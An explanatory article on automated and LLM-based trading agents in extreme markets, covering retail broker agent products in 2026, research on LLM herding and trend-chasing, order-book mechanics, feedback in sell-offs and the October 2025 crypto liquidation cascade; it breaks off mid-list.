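# Automated trading agents in market crashes: amplified errors, human accountability and the explanation of losses

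## What is being delegated, and what is an extreme market?

In automated trading, software decides when to buy or sell shares, currencies, cryptocurrencies and other assets, and sends the orders to market. In the 1980s, large institutions began programming computers to trade baskets of shares at once, and by about 2010 most share trading in the United States involved algorithms. Since 2026, some retail brokers have let customers delegate these tasks to a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, which takes instructions in ordinary English.

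A trading agent is software that decides on and places orders without a person choosing each one. Its owner is the person or firm that set it running and whose money it trades. An agent's mistakes cost little on most days, but the same mistakes can cost a great deal when prices move violently. It may then be hard to establish what went wrong and who should answer for it. Much of this depends on how large a decision the owner delegated to the agent.

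### Four kinds of agent

An execution algorithm decides the least. When a pension fund has decided to sell 500,000 shares, for example, the algorithm chooses how to split the order and when to send each piece, often aiming for an average price close to the market's average for the day. It cannot choose to sell a different share, though it may execute the order badly.

A fixed-rule strategy determines whether to trade at all by following a rule that a person wrote in full beforehand. For example, it may buy when the average price of the last 50 days rises above the average of the last 200, and sell when it drops back below. Given the same prices, it places the same orders, and anyone with the code can see why.

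Developers of a trained statistical model choose the data and the quantity to predict, such as the next hour's change in price, but they do not write the rule themselves. A fitting procedure adjusts the model's numerical parameters, possibly millions of them, until its predictions match past prices as closely as possible. Further code then turns each new prediction into an order. The developers can test the result, but they often cannot state in words what rule the model follows.

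An LLM agent works from text as well as numbers. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, describes a loop in which the agent takes in prices, news and charts, retrieves stored notes on earlier decisions, reasons about what to do, sends an order, and carries the outcome into the next round. The owner's instructions are written in prose, which leaves some details unspecified. For example, a sample instruction in *Agentic Trading overview*, a help page from the US retail broker Robinhood, tells the agent to buy $100 of a stock every time it falls 2 percent or more in a day. A programmer coding that as a fixed rule would have to decide whether to measure the fall from yesterday's close or today's high, and whether a stock that dips, recovers and dips again counts twice. An LLM agent makes these choices itself, and may make them differently from one day to the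 next, since the same prompt can produce different answers.

The model also has tendencies from its training that the owner did not choose. Jake Nesler, a software engineer, spent two and a half weeks teaching Claude how he thought about risk and position size, then gave it $100,000 of simulated money. According to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started*, the agent kept favouring large, steady companies, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly into riskier trades. After that tuning, it gained about 7 percent in 30 days, against roughly 4.5 percent for the S&P 500 index, with drops of as much as 22 percent. The newspaper attributes the agent's caution to the large amount of conventional financial advice in its training data, which is plausible but can hardly be confirmed from one agent.

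Firms combine these kinds of software. For example, an LLM agent may pick the trade and an execution algorithm may fill it. Most well-documented trading disasters involve the older software, but the new systems being deployed to private investors are mostly LLM agents.

### The path of an order

A Robinhood customer who types the $100 instruction into Claude Desktop or ChatGPT controls the wording, the choice of model, the amount of money in the account and whether the agent must ask before it trades.

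Control then passes to the company that runs the model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI. That company trained the model, can change or withdraw it, and handles the customer's account data under its own terms. The model only produces text. Some of that text is a request to use a tool, which the agent software, the program wrapped around the model, carries out. This program also stores the instruction, starts the model on schedule, supplies it with prices, and can block an order. FinAgent Orchestration's *Live Trading with Robinhood*, the manual for one such program, describes a risk check on every order, followed by two switches. The owner ticks a box for the agent, and whoever runs the server must separately turn execution on. While the server's switch is off, which is the default, the program fetches the real portfolio, gets the model's decisions, submits each order that passes the risk check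 for Robinhood's review, and records it as skipped. An owner who builds an agent at home can leave out all of these checks.

The agent's requests reach the broker through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI systems to outside services. Robinhood decides which tools the agent can use through this connection. The tools described in Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* include ones for fetching live quotes, simulating an order to see any warnings, placing orders and cancelling them. The agent can see all the customer's Robinhood accounts but can trade in only one, which the customer opens and funds for the purpose.

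From this point the $100 purchase is handled like any other order. Robinhood's brokerage company either rejects it or sends it to an exchange or to a trading firm that fills retail orders itself. The exchange or trading firm finds the other side of the trade. A sister company of the broker then clears the trade, making sure that the cash and shares change hands.

For the agents that Robinhood began offering inside its own app in September 2026, the broker also supplies the agent software, and only the model comes from outside. Under Robinhood's *AI Agent Agreement*, a set of terms for employees who tested the product before release, the company operates the tools, the interface and the account connection, but does not own or train the LLM. Under the same terms, pausing the agent stops new instructions but does not cancel an order that the broker has already received. The public terms may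 differ, but the problem is a general one, because a switch in the agent software cannot stop an order that has already left it.

### The order book and the cost of selling

An exchange keeps an order book for each stock, which lists the offers to buy (bids) and offers to sell (asks) that are waiting for a match. Here is a small invented example.

| Price | Shares buyers want | Shares sellers offer |
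|---|---|---|
| $100.60 | | 600 |
| $100.20 | | 400 |
| $100.10 | | 200 |
| $100.00 | 200 | |
| $99.90 | 300 | |
| $99.50 | 500 | |
| $98.00 | 1,000 | |

A market order trades at once at whatever prices the book holds. An agent that sells 100 shares this way gets $100.00 for each and leaves the best bid unchanged. An agent that sells 1,000 gets $100.00 each for 200 shares, $99.90 for 300 and $99.50 for 500. It receives $99,720, which is $280 less than it would have received at the quoted price of $100.00, and the best remaining bid is $98.00. An order's price impact is the change in price that it causes. Liquidity is how much an owner can buy or sell at once without moving the price much, and this book is liquid enough for a sale of 100 shares but not 1,000.

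A limit order sets the worst price the owner will accept but does not guarantee a sale. With a limit of $99.90, the agent would sell 500 of its 1,000 shares, and the other 500 would wait in the order book and might never sell.

A stop-loss is a standing instruction to sell once the price falls to a set level. Suppose a second owner has one at $99.60. The large market order's last trades, at $99.50, trigger it. In its common form, a stop-loss then becomes a market order, so the second owner sells at the best remaining bid, $98.00. The set level determines when the sale begins but doesn't guarantee the price.

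Borrowing magnifies all of this. Leverage means trading with borrowed money, and margin is the owner's stake, which the broker holds as security for the loan. An owner with $5,000 who borrows another $5,000 can buy 100 shares at $100. If the price falls 10 percent, the shares are worth $9,000, the debt is still $5,000, and the stake has shrunk to $4,000, a loss of 20 percent. An owner who put up $1,000 and borrowed $9,000 would have nothing left. The broker will usually demand more cash or sell the position well before the stake reaches zero. A sale by the broker is called a forced liquidation.

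Margin loans are common among retail investors. Robinhood (2026) reported margin balances of $22.9 billion across all its customers in its operating data for October 2026. The terms for the employee test of its agents also covered margin accounts and included a warning that testers could lose more than their initial investment. A separate account for the agent therefore caps the loss only if the agent trades without borrowing.

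After a large price move, an exchange may halt trading in a share to give people time to find out what is happening. An agent that holds the share cannot sell it on that exchange during the halt, whatever its rule or reasoning, and the first price afterwards may be far from the last price before it.

### What makes a market extreme

It is more useful to call a market extreme when the conditions that an agent relies on stop holding than when prices fall a long way, because the size of a fall is a poor guide to how dangerous it is for the agent. A share that falls 3 percent in two minutes may be much more dangerous than one that loses 30 percent over a year of orderly trading, with plenty of buyers every day and time to act on each piece of news.

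Liquidity is the clearest case. If the buyers at $99.90 and $99.50 withdraw their bids from the book above, the same market order for 1,000 shares sells 200 at $100.00 and 800 at $98.00. The agent has made the same decision, but the shortfall against the quoted price has risen from $280 to $1,600.

Speed matters because every agent acts on market data that is already slightly out of date. The fastest trading algorithms respond in thousandths of a second or less. An LLM agent has to fetch quotes, generate its reasoning and send a request, which can take seconds or longer, and waiting for a person to approve the order adds to the delay. Scheduled agents also have gaps between runs. In Robinhood's employee test, an automation could run at most once a minute, and in a fast market the best bid can drop from $100 to $98 well within a minute.

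News becomes less reliable when there is most of it. Rumours, corrections and old stories circulate together, and some reports are false. Unreliable news affects a fixed-rule strategy indirectly if the strategy uses only prices, because other traders' reactions move those prices. An LLM agent reads the reports and may act on them directly. Robinhood warns customers that agents can act on incomplete or outdated information, and that the agents' strategies may do poorly in certain market conditions.

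Finally, the data may be unlike anything the agent has handled before. A statistical model fitted to calm years has little basis for predicting what happens when shares that normally move separately all fall together. An LLM's training data will include many written accounts of past crashes, but that is not the same as experience of trading through one. Research on these agents does not yet fill the gap. Xia and colleagues found 80 studies that tested an agent's trading decisions in a backtest (a run on historical prices), a simulation or a live market, and only 47 of them reported explicit transaction costs. For the other 33, a reader cannot tell whether the agent would still make a profit after trading costs on an ordinary day, and those costs are the first to rise in a thin market.

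These conditions tend to occur together. Dealers who cannot tell whether a report is true withdraw their bids, and with fewer bids left in the order book, each sale moves the price further.

### Retail agents in late 2026

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood (2026) announced that customers could connect their own AI agents to a dedicated trading account. The service began as a test version limited to shares, with a notification for every trade and a button to disconnect the agent. According to the comparison site Finder, it now also covers options and cryptocurrency, but not futures or options orders that combine several contracts.

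The in-app agents followed at the end of September, and customers need no technical skill to use them. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reported that all of the broker's roughly 29 million customers would get access that week. In the demonstration he saw, the user named an agent, chose among two OpenAI models and one from Anthropic, and gave the agent orders in plain English. Customers can limit how much the agent trades at a time. Roberts also described "Loops", which let an agent trade every morning or all night. A month later, Robinhood's product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still listed them as coming soon.

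Roberts wrote that users can opt to confirm each trade, but according to Robinhood's product page, approvals are on by default. The broker's own description is the better evidence for its in-app agents, and either way the customer can let the agent trade without asking. Protection is weaker for outside agents. In November, Finder found that Robinhood was still introducing approvals for them and that some customers did not have the setting. Those customers can tell the agent to show them each order first, but they then depend on the agent following that instruction, or on any confirmation the AI platform requires. According to Robinhood's help pages, an agent told to act without approval can place trades unconfirmed, and the customer is responsible for them.

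Other platforms hand over more or less than this:

- Webull also lets customers connect an outside agent, and Finder notes that it allows futures and event contracts (bets on outcomes such as elections).
- SoFi offers a more cautious design called Composer, which carries out predefined strategies that the customer has reviewed. In the terms used above, that is a fixed-rule strategy.
- eToro, Public and Coinbase let users connect their own agents, according to Roberts, although Finder describes Public as keeping the AI inside its own app. Benzinga's *Coinbase Brings Trading to ChatGPT. Is Robinhood Facing a New Rival?* (2026) reported a further step by Coinbase in late November.
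- The crypto exchanges OKX, Bybit and Kraken and the prediction market Polymarket have built interfaces that make it easier for agents to place trades. The Los Angeles Times points to the commercial reason: bots trade often, and exchanges earn their money from volume.

The sums traded by agents are still small. Robinhood had counted over 150,000 customers with agent accounts by late September. Finder later reported about 200,000 customers and more than $1.6 billion of trades since the launch, figures it attributes to Robinhood. Those customers make up around 0.7 percent of Robinhood's 28.9 million funded customers, and the trades average about $8,000 per agent account. By comparison, all Robinhood customers together traded $325 billion of shares in October alone.

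Roberts reported that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day, but that count probably includes quote requests and other tool calls. If they were all trades, the whole $1.6 billion would amount to about $53 for each trade of a single day. The Information reported that Robinhood has been giving agents access to more kinds of data, including company earnings and technical indicators, so they have more to look up.

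## Does a machine take the emotion out of trading?

Many owners hand their trades to software because they do not trust themselves to stay calm. "Agents are very unemotional," Sumer Malhotra, who co-founded a trading terminal for prediction markets, said in the Los Angeles Times. This may be true in the sense that an agent feels nothing, but an owner has more reason to care whether the agent's choices follow panicked prices or copy panicked text, and whether owner and agent together trade more calmly than the owner would alone. An agent that feels nothing could still sell at the bottom of a crash because its model predicts further falls or because its owner tells it to.

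### The errors that delegation should prevent

The best-known trading error is the disposition effect, the tendency to sell investments that have gained and keep those that have lost. Odean (1998), in *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?*, measured it in 10,000 accounts at a discount broker between 1987 and 1993. He rebuilt the customers' portfolios and compared the gains and losses they took with those they could have taken. A share a customer kept counted as a paper gain if its price range that day lay entirely above the customer's average purchase price, and as a paper loss if it lay entirely below. Customers sold winners at a much higher rate than losers, except in December, when taxes gave them a reason to sell losers.

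Odean also tested whether customers had sound reasons for the habit. They did not seem to be rebalancing their portfolios or avoiding the higher cost of trading low-priced shares, and their portfolios' later performance did not justify it. The habit lowered their returns, particularly in taxable accounts.

Ben-David and Hirshleifer (2011), in *Are Investors Really Reluctant to Realize their Losses?*, cast doubt on the popular explanation that people find selling at a loss painful because it turns the purchase into a definite mistake. If people simply disliked taking losses, their willingness to sell should jump when a share moves from a small loss to a small gain. They found little evidence of a jump. The probability of selling rose with the size of the gain or the loss, and investors who had bought recently were much more likely to sell a big loser than a small one.

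Some of what looks like emotion may therefore come from beliefs about future prices. This weakens the case for delegating trades to software, which can make a bad forecast as easily as a person can. The readiness to sell assets that have recently lost a lot also resembles panic selling, although a large loss may come with news that justifies the sale.

### A rule made in calm

The best argument for delegation is that an owner can make a decision while calm and have an agent apply it, instead of having to decide again while frightened. This holds whichever explanation is right. Suppose an owner decides to keep a fund unless it falls 15 percent, and then to sell half. If the fund falls 9 percent and the owner is frightened, the agent keeps the fund when the owner might have sold everything. If it falls 15 percent, the agent makes the sale that the owner might have put off in the hope of a recovery.

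The closest thing to a test of this is a study of an older kind of software. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) examines a tool that an Indian brokerage offered its clients. The tool used past prices to calculate how much of each share a client should hold to balance return and risk well, and the client could then make all the trades with one click. After clients began using it, they showed less of the disposition effect, chased rising shares less, and were less prone to trade mainly the best and worst performers in their portfolios. None of these biases disappeared. Clients who had held fewer than five shares ended up with more diversified portfolios and better performance, while those who had held more than ten traded more, with no effect on their average performance.

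People who adopt such a tool may already be changing their habits, so D'Acunto and colleagues also used a campaign in which the brokerage's advisers phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients whom advisers tried to reach on the same day but who did not pick up. This comparison confirmed the main results. It is better than a before-and-after test, but the first group excludes clients who answered and turned the tool down, while the second still includes clients who would have done so. Some of the difference may still come from who was willing to try the tool.

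Part of the improvement may also be mechanical, since the tool's own trades should not show these biases. This hardly matters to the owner, whose account is better off either way. The more serious limitation is that clients had to authorise every trade. D'Acunto and colleagues point out that this control helps people who distrust algorithms to use one, but also leaves room for poor self-control and overtrading. Their results support the claim that a person using software can trade more calmly than the person alone, at least when the software is a simple optimiser. But we cannot tell from a comparison built around promotional phone calls whether those clients would have followed the tool in a crash.

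### Do LLM agents follow the crowd?

An LLM agent is a harder case than an optimiser because its model learned from text written by people who were sometimes frightened or greedy. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI: Taming the Animal Spirits*, Hansen and Lee (2026) tested whether such agents herd, which means ignoring their private information and following other traders. Both authors work in the Federal Reserve System, but the views in the paper are their own. It first appeared as a staff working paper in 2025.

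They repeated a 2009 experiment that Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino ran with 32 financial professionals. Participants trade an asset that turns out to be worth either 0 or 100. Each receives a private signal, white for good news or blue for bad, that is right 70 percent of the time. They also see the current price and the earlier trades, and say whether they would buy, sell or do nothing for each possible signal. One participant's choice then goes through, and a market maker (the dealer on the other side of the trade) adjusts the price.

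In the first version, everyone knows there has been news about the asset. The price already reflects what earlier trades reveal, and a trader always does best by following their own signal. In the second version, the market maker doesn't know whether there has been news, so it adjusts the price too little. A trader who does know can sometimes do better by following the crowd. Hansen and Lee put four LLMs in the professionals' place and measured how often each followed its own signal on both colours.

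| | Price fully reflects earlier trades | Price adjusts too little |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 45.7% | 50.9% |
| Average of the four LLMs | 61.0% | 97.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.0% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 37.1% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97.7% | 100% |
| Nova Pro | 38.3% | 89.5% |

None of the models herded in either version. But in the first version, two of the four followed their own signals less often than the professionals did, mostly because they traded when the signal was one colour and did nothing when it was the other. The professionals went against their own signal to join the crowd in only about 5 percent of decisions in the first version and 6 percent in the second, so the gap in herding is smaller than it might appear from the table.

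Hansen and Lee call following one's own signal "rational", but in the second version it was the wrong choice in more than a third of the models' decisions. In one session, there had been four purchases, one sale and one turn without a trade, and the price was about 62. Claude 3.7 reasoned that a bad signal left a 30 percent chance of a value of 100, so the asset was worth 30 and it should sell. That reasoning left out the other traders' actions, although nearly all of them also had signals. Each purchase multiplies the odds of the high value by about 2.26, and each sale cancels one purchase. Three net purchases therefore bring the odds to about 11.5 to 1, and the bad signal cuts them to about 4.9 to 1. This gives the high value an 83 percent chance, so buying at 62 was the better choice.

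The agents did not follow the crowd because they ignored what other traders were doing, but extra instructions changed that. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on how to maximise profit, the share of decisions that followed the private signal fell from 97 to 19 percent, and the agents herded in 47 percent of decisions. Their average expected payoff roughly quadrupled. Hansen and Lee treat this guidance as a stand-in for the tuning that a financial firm would probably do before using such a model. If they are right, the agents that firms deploy may herd much more than the untuned ones did.

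Haoyang Liu, who discussed the paper at a conference of central bank researchers, accepted that the experiments do not show more herding by AI but questioned how far that result applies to real markets. Almost everything an AI system can read about a company is public, so it is unclear what would count as its private signal. The human results date from before 2009. Liu also suggested that finance professionals who help to train the models may have taught them not to herd, in which case the result reflects that training rather than how the models reason under pressure.

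The experiment also gives every agent some information of its own. Agents without any may behave differently. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* describes an experiment outside finance in which groups of GPT, Claude and Llama models tended to adopt the majority view even when they had no information about which option was better. A trading agent that cannot tell whether a rumour is true may be more like those models than like an agent whose signal is right 70 percent of the time. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), no experiment has yet tested whether AI agents herd more in stressed markets.

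### Human habits without human feelings

Some results do fit the picture of an unemotional trader. Hansen and Lee's agents followed their private signal in 97 percent of decisions when told that each unit of profit would pay nothing, and in 95 percent when told it would pay a million pounds. A person might find a million pounds harder to ignore, though the payment to the models was hypothetical.

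Changing the labels had a much larger effect. With green for good news and red for bad, the agents followed their signals in 98.5 percent of decisions. When Hansen and Lee swapped the colours and explained the new meaning, this fell to 50.8 percent, and in a quarter of decisions the agents bought on bad news or sold on good. The information was identical in both runs. The models had presumably learned from human writing that red means losses, and the instructions did not fully override the association. The role given in the prompt also made a difference in one set of runs, where agents with the role of a human followed their signals 90 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for those with the role of a robo-adviser.

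LLM agents may also reproduce the disposition effect, the tendency of investors to sell assets that have gained value and keep those that have lost it. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran simulated markets with 14 different LLMs, usually with 20 copies of one model trading against each other. Agents were more likely to be net sellers when the price was above what they had paid, even after Ouyang and Sui accounted for the agents' own price forecasts.

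This evidence is weaker than it looks because Ouyang and Sui counted the agents' starting shares as bought at 14. A "gain" on those shares therefore meant that the price was above their true value, so selling was sensible. The forecasts do not fully solve this problem, since they concern the market price rather than what a share is worth.

Their evidence of trend-chasing is more convincing. After a 10 percent rise in the most recent period, agents' forecasts of the return over the next ten periods were about 6 percentage points higher, although the true value never changed. Agents also acted on their forecasts more fully than human investors usually do. Ouyang and Sui suggest that this is because people hesitate or forget to log in, whereas an LLM's forecast becomes part of the text from which it produces its order. Human inertia gives investors some protection from their bad forecasts, though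 it also loses them money when they forecast well.

Models differ greatly in how prone they are to bubbles. In Ouyang and Sui's markets, Llama 3.1 70B produced severe bubbles, while the newer Llama 3.3 70B priced the shares at almost exactly 14. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues found a similar range among 15 LLMs in a market where six agents forecast the next price. The current price was the average forecast plus a dividend of 3, divided by 1.05. If all six forecast 60, the asset's true value, the price is 60. If they all forecast 100, the price is about 98, which makes the forecast look nearly right. Some models settled near 60, while others produced bubbles like those of human participants.

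Saxena and colleagues found that more capable models were not reliably steadier. Some advanced models stayed close to the true value among copies of themselves but began to follow trends when the other agents did. Following trends could be profitable for them but could also make prices swing more. The researchers use "machine spirits" to mean departures from rational forecasting that come from a model's design and training rather than from emotion.

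An agent can also take its view directly from what it reads. *Fin-Bias* (2026), a test of LLM stock decisions, measured how closely models agreed with professional analysts. Even when the text left out the analysts' ratings, agreement for proprietary models such as GPT-5 and Claude generally averaged between the mid-80s and low 90s in percent. Adding the ratings pushed many models above 90 percent. This suggests the models give weight to the stated opinion, but agreement was already so high without the ratings that it is hard to separate copying from independent agreement.

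LLM agents often extrapolate recent prices, and labels and stated opinions change their choices, so the claim that they do not copy the market around them has little support. There is less evidence on panic, because the agents in the market experiments read prices, signals and trading records, not frightened posts or alarming headlines. An agent that reads the news can sell on a headline without feeling fear, but these experiments do not measure how often it would.

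### How the owner's emotions get back in

Jake Nesler built his trading agent after burning out from trading options around his day job. He told the Los Angeles Times that he wanted "a proxy for the way I think". In its first week, the agent showed the restraint that delegation is supposed to bring. When Nvidia's shares jumped after its earnings report, it considered buying but decided against it, which saved the simulated account an estimated $10,000. It then lost money on a series of speculative trades.

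The software was more cautious than Nesler when left alone, but he kept pushing it into riskier trades, and the account ended up taking the risks he wanted. One person trading with simulated money cannot show how owners behave in general. The case does show that using a cautious agent does not guarantee cautious trading if the owner can keep changing its instructions.

Nesler also gave the agent about $30 of real money to bet on the prediction market Kalshi. It did badly on sports and won about 60 percent of its trades on the price of Bitcoin, but it eventually lost all the money. "It feels like a slot machine," he said.

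LLM agents make this kind of interference easier. An owner can change an LLM agent's strategy by typing "be more aggressive" or "get me out of everything", whereas changing a fixed-rule strategy means editing the rule, which takes at least a moment's thought. Less direct wording can also affect how an agent trades. Ouyang and Sui could make bubbles larger or smaller with prompts that encouraged or discouraged particular biases. They did this deliberately, but an excited owner might write a similar prompt without meaning to.

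The owner may also switch the agent off too early. Slides on the robo-advice study by D'Acunto and colleagues cite work by Hosanagar and Cronk (2016) suggesting that people lose trust in algorithms more quickly than in humans. Suppose an agent is set to sell half a holding after a 15 percent fall and buy it back once the price recovers. If the owner loses faith after the sale and switches the agent off, the account takes the loss and misses the recovery. This is worse than following the plan, and could be worse than having no plan.

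No equivalent of the Indian study exists for LLM agents, so there is no good evidence yet that an owner and agent together are calmer than the owner alone. An owner who wants a calm decision to last has to make it harder to reverse, for example by imposing a one-day delay on any instruction to take more risk. Delaying an instruction to stop the agent would be dangerous, because the agent may be malfunctioning. The owner therefore has to be able to stop the agent at once, which means the owner can also stop it in a panic.

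## How does automated trading make a fall deeper?

When an agent sells in a falling market, it lowers the price that every other agent reads, and some of those agents may respond by selling too. A small fall can then become a large one without any further bad news. The size of the fall depends on how much selling each drop in price triggers and how many buyers remain to absorb it.

### The feedback formula

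Suppose bad news pushes a share's price down by 2 percent, and every fall of 1 percent sets off automatic sales that push it down by another 0.5 percent. The first fall of 2 percent causes a second of 1 percent, which causes a third of 0.5 percent, and so on. The falls add up to 4 percent, twice the original fall.

More generally, let D be the initial fall and g the further fall, in percent, that each 1 percent fall sets off. The total fall T is

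T = D + gD + g²D + g³D + …

Multiplying both sides by g gives the same list without its first term. Subtracting this from the original leaves T − gT = D, and therefore

T = D / (1 − g)

This holds only while g is below 1, so that each round of selling is smaller than the last. An initial fall of 2 percent grows as follows.

| g | Total fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 0.2 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 4% |
| 0.8 | 10% |
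| 0.9 | 20% |
| 1 or more | Continues until other buyers arrive or the sellers run out |

The value of g is the amount of selling that a 1 percent fall triggers, multiplied by how far each dollar of selling moves the price. Suppose a 1 percent fall triggers $50 million of sales, and it takes $100 million of sales to move the price by 1 percent. Then g is 0.5. If some buyers withdraw, so that $62.5 million of sales moves the price by 1 percent, g rises to 0.8. The total fall grows from 4 percent to 10 percent, although no seller has changed its rule. If it takes only $50 million of sales to move the price by 1 percent, g reaches 1.

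The formula treats g as constant, but in a real crash it can change from minute to minute.

### Rules that sell when prices fall

The stop-loss is the simplest case. In the order book described earlier, the second owner's stop-loss sold at $98.00, and that sale would have triggered a third owner's stop-loss at $98.50. Owners tend to set their stop-losses at similar prices, such as round numbers or prices just below a recent low, so g may be close to zero until the price reaches a cluster of stop-losses, and then jump.

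Trend-following rules also sell after a fall. A rule based on 200-day averages reacts too slowly to matter within a day, but one that uses the last few minutes of prices can add to a crash.

Other strategies respond to the size of price moves rather than their direction. Suppose a fund invested in shares aims to keep its volatility, the typical size of its ups and downs, at 10 percent a year. If the market's volatility rises from 10 to 20 percent, the fund has to sell half its shares, even if its managers expect prices to recover. Volatility usually rises when prices drop, so these funds tend to sell when the market is already falling, which can push prices down further.

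An LLM agent may sell after a fall without any such rule if it chases trends, as Ouyang and Sui's simulated agents did.

### When market makers withdraw

The second part of g, price impact, depends largely on market makers, dealers who earn the difference between their buying and selling prices. Much of this work is now automated. A market maker has reason to keep buying during a fall, because it can profit from impatient sellers if the price recovers. But it also has reason to stop, because its capital is limited, it already holds shares bought on the way down, and the sellers may know something it does not.

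The evidence on what automated firms do is more favourable than many accounts of crashes suggest. Brogaard, Carrion and colleagues (2018), in *High frequency trading and extreme price movements*, studied high-frequency traders, firms whose software trades very often and which end the day holding almost nothing. These firms usually had no obligation to steady the market. Co-author Sokolov's thesis, *Three Essays on Liquidity in Modern Markets* (2017), includes a version of the study with the full method.

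The researchers used Nasdaq's records of 26 fast-trading firms trading 40 large stocks in 2008 and 2009. They divided the two years into ten-second intervals. For each stock, they selected the 0.1 percent of intervals with the largest price movements, after removing the part of each movement that the wider market explained. This gave about 45,200 extreme movements, averaging 0.48 percent. They then measured whether the fast traders' combined orders went with or against each movement.

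On average, the fast traders absorbed a net 243 shares from other traders in each extreme movement, and 546 in the largest quarter of movements. They did this whether or not the price later recovered, and there was little evidence that they had caused the movements.

Fast traders traded against or with an extreme price movement depending on how many stocks moved at once. When one stock moved alone, they traded a net 1,296 shares against the movement. When two or more stocks had extreme movements in the same ten seconds, they traded a net 549 shares per stock in the direction of the movement. These joint movements made up 57 percent of the sample. Fast traders were roughly neutral when exactly two stocks moved and added to the movement when three or more did.

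Sokolov attributes the change to risk. A firm that buys one falling stock can offset the risk with the rest of its holdings, but that is much harder when many stocks are falling together. He estimated that the firms' combined holdings could lose $936 in the next ten seconds when one stock had an extreme movement, and over $5,000 when more than ten did. The higher risk probably set off the firms' automatic risk limits. Their support also weakened as extreme movements recurred, and after about four in a day they were no longer absorbing shares on balance.

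Automated traders therefore tend to steady a price when only one stock is in trouble and to stop doing so when the trouble spreads. Other research cited in the thesis found a similar withdrawal in the flash crash of May 2010. The study is limited because Nasdaq handled only 30 to 40 percent of trading in these stocks, the data are old, and a movement of half a percent is small compared with a crash. Even when stocks moved together, the fast traders added less pressure than they normally did for a price change of that size.

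### Forced liquidation and the crypto fall of October 2025

A forced liquidation does not depend on anyone's prediction of the price. Forced liquidations are easiest to observe in cryptocurrency markets, where traders borrow heavily and some exchanges publish every trade.

Much of this borrowing is done through perpetual futures, contracts that follow the price of a cryptocurrency and never expire. *Autodeleveraging* (Chitra, 2025) gives the example of a trader who puts up $1,000 to hold a $10,000 position. A 10 percent fall would wipe out the stake, so the exchange's liquidation engine, the program that monitors each account, closes the position after a fall of 9 percent. The stake covers the loss if the engine can sell before the price is down 10 percent. But if the price falls 12 percent before the engine finds buyers, the position has lost $1,200 and the exchange is $200 short. Some exchanges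 let customers hold positions worth 125 times their stake, so a fall of only 0.8 percent would wipe out the stake.

An insurance fund covers these shortfalls first. If the fund runs out, the exchange closes profitable positions to cancel losing ones, a process called auto-deleveraging. Most exchanges start with the traders who have the highest combination of profit and leverage. This keeps more forced sales off the order book, but it can hurt cautious traders. An agent that owns Bitcoin and bets against it for protection may lose that protection while the price is still falling.

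On 10 October 2025, exchanges used all of these measures. Binance, the largest crypto exchange, later said that markets were already under pressure from trade-war headlines and that traders held more than $100 billion in Bitcoin futures and options. As prices fell, it said, market makers' automated risk controls cut the firms' exposure, according to MEXC's *Binance pins crypto's worst-ever liquidation day on macro risks, not exchange failure*. Binance had an interest in blaming the market rather than its own systems, but *When October Surprise Meets Crypto Liquidity Drought* (2025), by the data firm Kaiko, also described market makers pulling back. Molly White reported in her newsletter that some critics accused market makers of deserting the market or even withdrawing together for profit, while others saw ordinary caution by firms with no duty to stay. Whatever the motive, with fewer buyers,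 each forced sale pushed prices down further.

The totals reported for that day differ widely. The best-known figure is $19 billion of positions closed, cited for example in Bloomberg's *Binance Founder Zhao Denies Crypto Market Crash Accusations* (2026). Amberdata's *How 3.21b vanished in 60 seconds* counted $9.89 billion over 14 hours, including $6.93 billion in the 40 minutes after 20:50 UTC. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different exchanges, but outsiders can hardly resolve the discrepancy. Binance was among the three exchanges with the most liquidations, according to Coin Metrics' *The Great De-Leveraging*, but an earlier paper by Ramon Marc Garcia Seuma, *Where does the criticality live?* (2026), notes that it no longer publishes a record of each liquidation.

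Both totals also measure the value of the positions rather than the money traders lost. If traders had put up a tenth of the value of their positions, they would have had $1.9 billion of their own money behind $19 billion of positions.

The figures for Hyperliquid, an exchange that records its trades on a public blockchain, are more reliable because anyone can recount them. Chitra found that the exchange closed $2.1 billion of positions by auto-deleveraging in 12 minutes. *Risk-Based Auto-Deleveraging* (2026) put the day's total at $2.05 billion. The value of outstanding contracts on the exchange fell from $9.8 billion to $6.1 billion within hours, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)* (2026).

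The same records can be used to estimate g. In *Measuring the engine of a liquidation cascade*, Garcia Seuma (2026) measured both parts of g, apparently for Bitcoin contracts only. The table converts his estimates into the terms used above.

| Period (UTC) | Forced sales set off by a 1% fall | Sales needed to move the price 1% | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 October | $3.1 million | $99 million | 0.03 |
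| 10 October, 20:50–21:20 | $58.7 million | $300 million | 0.20 |
| 21:20–22:10 | $6.8 million | $49 million | 0.14 |
| 22:10–24:00 | $0.1 million | $4.2 million | 0.03 |

Forced selling was heaviest in the first half-hour. Later that evening, $4.2 million of sales was enough to move the price by 1 percent, but by then there was little left to liquidate. The two parts of g peaked at different times, so g stayed well below 1. The $300 million figure looks odd for a market that was losing buyers, but it may partly reflect that a large burst of selling usually moves the price less per dollar than a small sale does.

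If g is 0.2, feedback would add only a quarter to an initial fall. That seems low for a record liquidation, and there are three reasons to think it understates the danger.

- Hyperliquid has a backstop, a pool of money that takes over failing positions without selling them on the order book. It absorbed 63 percent of the forced sales after 20:50. Had they all reached the order book with the same impact per dollar, g in the first half-hour would have been roughly 0.5.
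- Forced sales on Binance and other exchanges also lowered the price that Hyperliquid's customers faced. Garcia Seuma accepts that g for the whole market could be higher than for one exchange.
- Bitcoin is the easiest cryptocurrency to sell. For the median contract on Hyperliquid between 9 October and 3 November, buyers within 1 percent of the price wanted only about $420,000 worth, according to *Slippage-at-Risk (SaR)*.

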